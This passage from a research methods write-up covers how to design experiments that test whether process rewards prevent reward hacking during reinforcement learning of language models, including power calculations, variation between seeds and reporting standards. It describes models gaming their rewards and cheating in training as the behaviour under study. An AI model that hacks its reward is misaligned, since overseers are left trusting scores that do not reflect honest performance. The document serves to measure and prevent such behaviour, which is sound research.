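Here *a* is the log-odds of hacking before training, *b* is how quickly they rise with drift under outcome rewards, and *c* is how much process rewards change that rate. The term *u* is each run's deviation, which accounts for differences between seeds. If *c* is zero, optimization strength explains the gap. If *b* is positive and *b* + *c* is zero or negative, the process reward prevents the rise. If *b* + *c* is positive but smaller than *b*, the process reward only slows it.

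The model assumes linear relationships, which would not hold if hacking began suddenly. It also treats KL distance as given, although discovering a hack can increase that distance. The experimenters should therefore also report the total effect by comparing the two rewards after equal numbers of updates.

### Tests that matching cannot replace

If a process-trained model never tries a hack, matching can't show whether the reward discourages hacking or the model never encountered the hack in training. Starting both arms from a model that already hacks tests this directly. MONA removed an established hack in the Camera Dropbox grid, which weak training could not have done. For language models, Khalifa and colleagues provide a starting point, a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to cheat from its fine-tuning data. They tried several remedies during reinforcement learning. All brought hacking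 below 20%, but only a penalty on detected hacks let the true reward recover and keep improving, so the test should measure honest performance as well as hacking.

The KL penalty should be zero in this test. Suppose the starting model hacks in 90% of attempts and the process reward scores a hack 0.5 below an honest response. If the starting model is also the reference policy, the optimal policy still hacks in 77% of attempts at λ = 0.5, compared with 6% at λ = 0.1. Using an earlier, honest model as the reference causes the opposite problem, because the penalty also pushes the model away from hacking.

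Another test is to swap the rewards midway. The experimenters make two copies of a checkpoint from each arm, then continue training one on the same reward and the other on the opposite reward. Both copies need the same optimizer state, since resetting it for only one would introduce another difference. If the switched copy's hack rate soon moves toward the other arm's, the current reward is probably the cause, but if it stays near the original arm's, earlier training matters more.

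Under the idealized updates used earlier, a swap can distinguish two process rewards that could both have looked safe in a short run beforehand. Suppose an outcome-trained model hacks in half its attempts when the experimenters switch it to a process reward. If the process reward scores hacks 0.5 below honest responses, the hack rate falls to 0.7% after 200 more updates. If it still scores hacks above honest responses, but with a quarter of the advantage they had under the outcome reward, the rate rises to 92%.

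The arm that looks safe should also continue until its gold performance levels off, unlike Heath's very short runs. Researchers should set the stopping rule in advance, such as stopping when gold performance has improved by less than one percentage point over the last quarter of the run. Even then, finding no hacks in 435 independent responses rules out only rates above about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A rarer hack could still spread with further training.

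### How many responses and how many runs

Suppose the true misbehavior rates are 5% and 10%. A standard formula gives the number of independent responses needed from each arm to detect the difference:

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *p̄* is their average. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each arm needs about 435 responses. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per arm.

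The software library *evalci* (2026) makes a similar calculation and can use simulation when the same problems tend to be hard for both models. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters in the design above because comparing the rewards at 20 checkpoints for each of four coefficients gives 80 chances to find a difference by luck. The experimenters should name one main comparison beforehand.

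The formula assumes independent responses, but all responses from one run come from a model with the same seed and training history. If *m* is the number of responses per run and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same run, each run is worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. Suppose the hack rate averages 7.5% and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which makes ρ about 0.02. Then 500 responses from one run are worth about 46 independent ones, and each arm needs ten runs to reach 435. Sampling more responses hardly helps, because no run can be worth more than 1/ρ, or 50. With five runs per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 12 or 13%, and even that is slightly optimistic for so few runs.

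Differences between seeds can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained models to decide when to speak in a group conversation. One reward was based only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They trained three models with each reward and measured how much the content of the reasoning affected decisions.

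| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions and use of reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Every result was statistically significant on its own. But if a researcher had trained one model with each reward, six of the nine possible pairs would have favored the bonus, two would have favored training without it, and one would have tied. The averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the individual response, is the experimental unit when comparing rewards.

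Other experiments with repeated training support this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed produced about twice the variation that the usual error bar allows for. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Both results come from ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance because the model generates its own training data. Heath points out that fixing the seed doesn't remove all variation, since some software gives slightly different results each time.

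The number of runs needed depends on the measure. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds for each of three ways of filtering tests, and the differences in failure rates were much larger than the spread between seeds. The time at which hacking begins is harder to estimate. *SimHack* ran each of eight recipes ten times, and using five runs to estimate the median onset in the other five gave an average error of 24%. It recorded runs that never reached the threshold as if onset came at the last update. This understates any delay, so an experimenter should mark such runs as having no onset yet.

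### A reward comparison across checkpoints

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) provide a useful model for part of this design in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained an agent on a computer-security task with four rewards, starting from the same checkpoint each time. One reward depended only on success. The others added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, a bonus for using less time, or both. They trained for 1,000 updates and evaluated the agent on 100 held-out attempts every 100 updates.

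| Reward | Best selected checkpoint | Update | Success at update 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 200 | 83% |
| Plus round bonus | 90% | 400 | 75% |
| Plus time bonus | 90% | 300 | 87% |
| Plus both bonuses | 87% | 200 | 79% |

The rewards looked almost equal at their best checkpoints but differed by up to 12 percentage points at the end of training. Success on the training problems stayed high throughout, so the training score alone would not have shown the decline. Normann and colleagues also held out a separate benchmark, which they used only to test the chosen model.

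The best checkpoint's score partly reflects luck, because it is the highest of ten noisy measurements. If a model's true success rate were 85% at every checkpoint, the highest of ten results from 100 attempts each would average about 90%. Re-testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of attempts would remove this bias.

In the final results, adding the round bonus lowered success by 8 points whether or not the time bonus was present. This is some evidence for a real effect, but the limited number of attempts alone gives that average difference a standard error of about 4 points. The paper reports no repeated reinforcement learning runs, so the variation between seeds is unknown and could be larger. The experiment also can't compare process with outcome rewards, because Normann and colleagues had no reliable way to check intermediate progress and did not use a process reward.

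### What a paper should report

Besides the training settings, a paper that compares reward types should report:

- The measure used to match the runs, why it suits the question, and the result under at least one other measure.
- Hack rate, gold performance, both proxy rewards and KL distance at regular checkpoints.
- KL distance per response and per token, with the response length, the estimator and the number of prompts.
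- The form of the KL penalty and whether it enters the reward or the loss.
- The result of every run, including those that collapsed, and error bars that treat runs as the independent units.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, and whether the final evaluation used new data.
- How the experimenters detected hacks, and how many hacks the detector missed in each arm.
- Whether the safer model was still improving when training stopped, and whether its reward could remove an existing hack.
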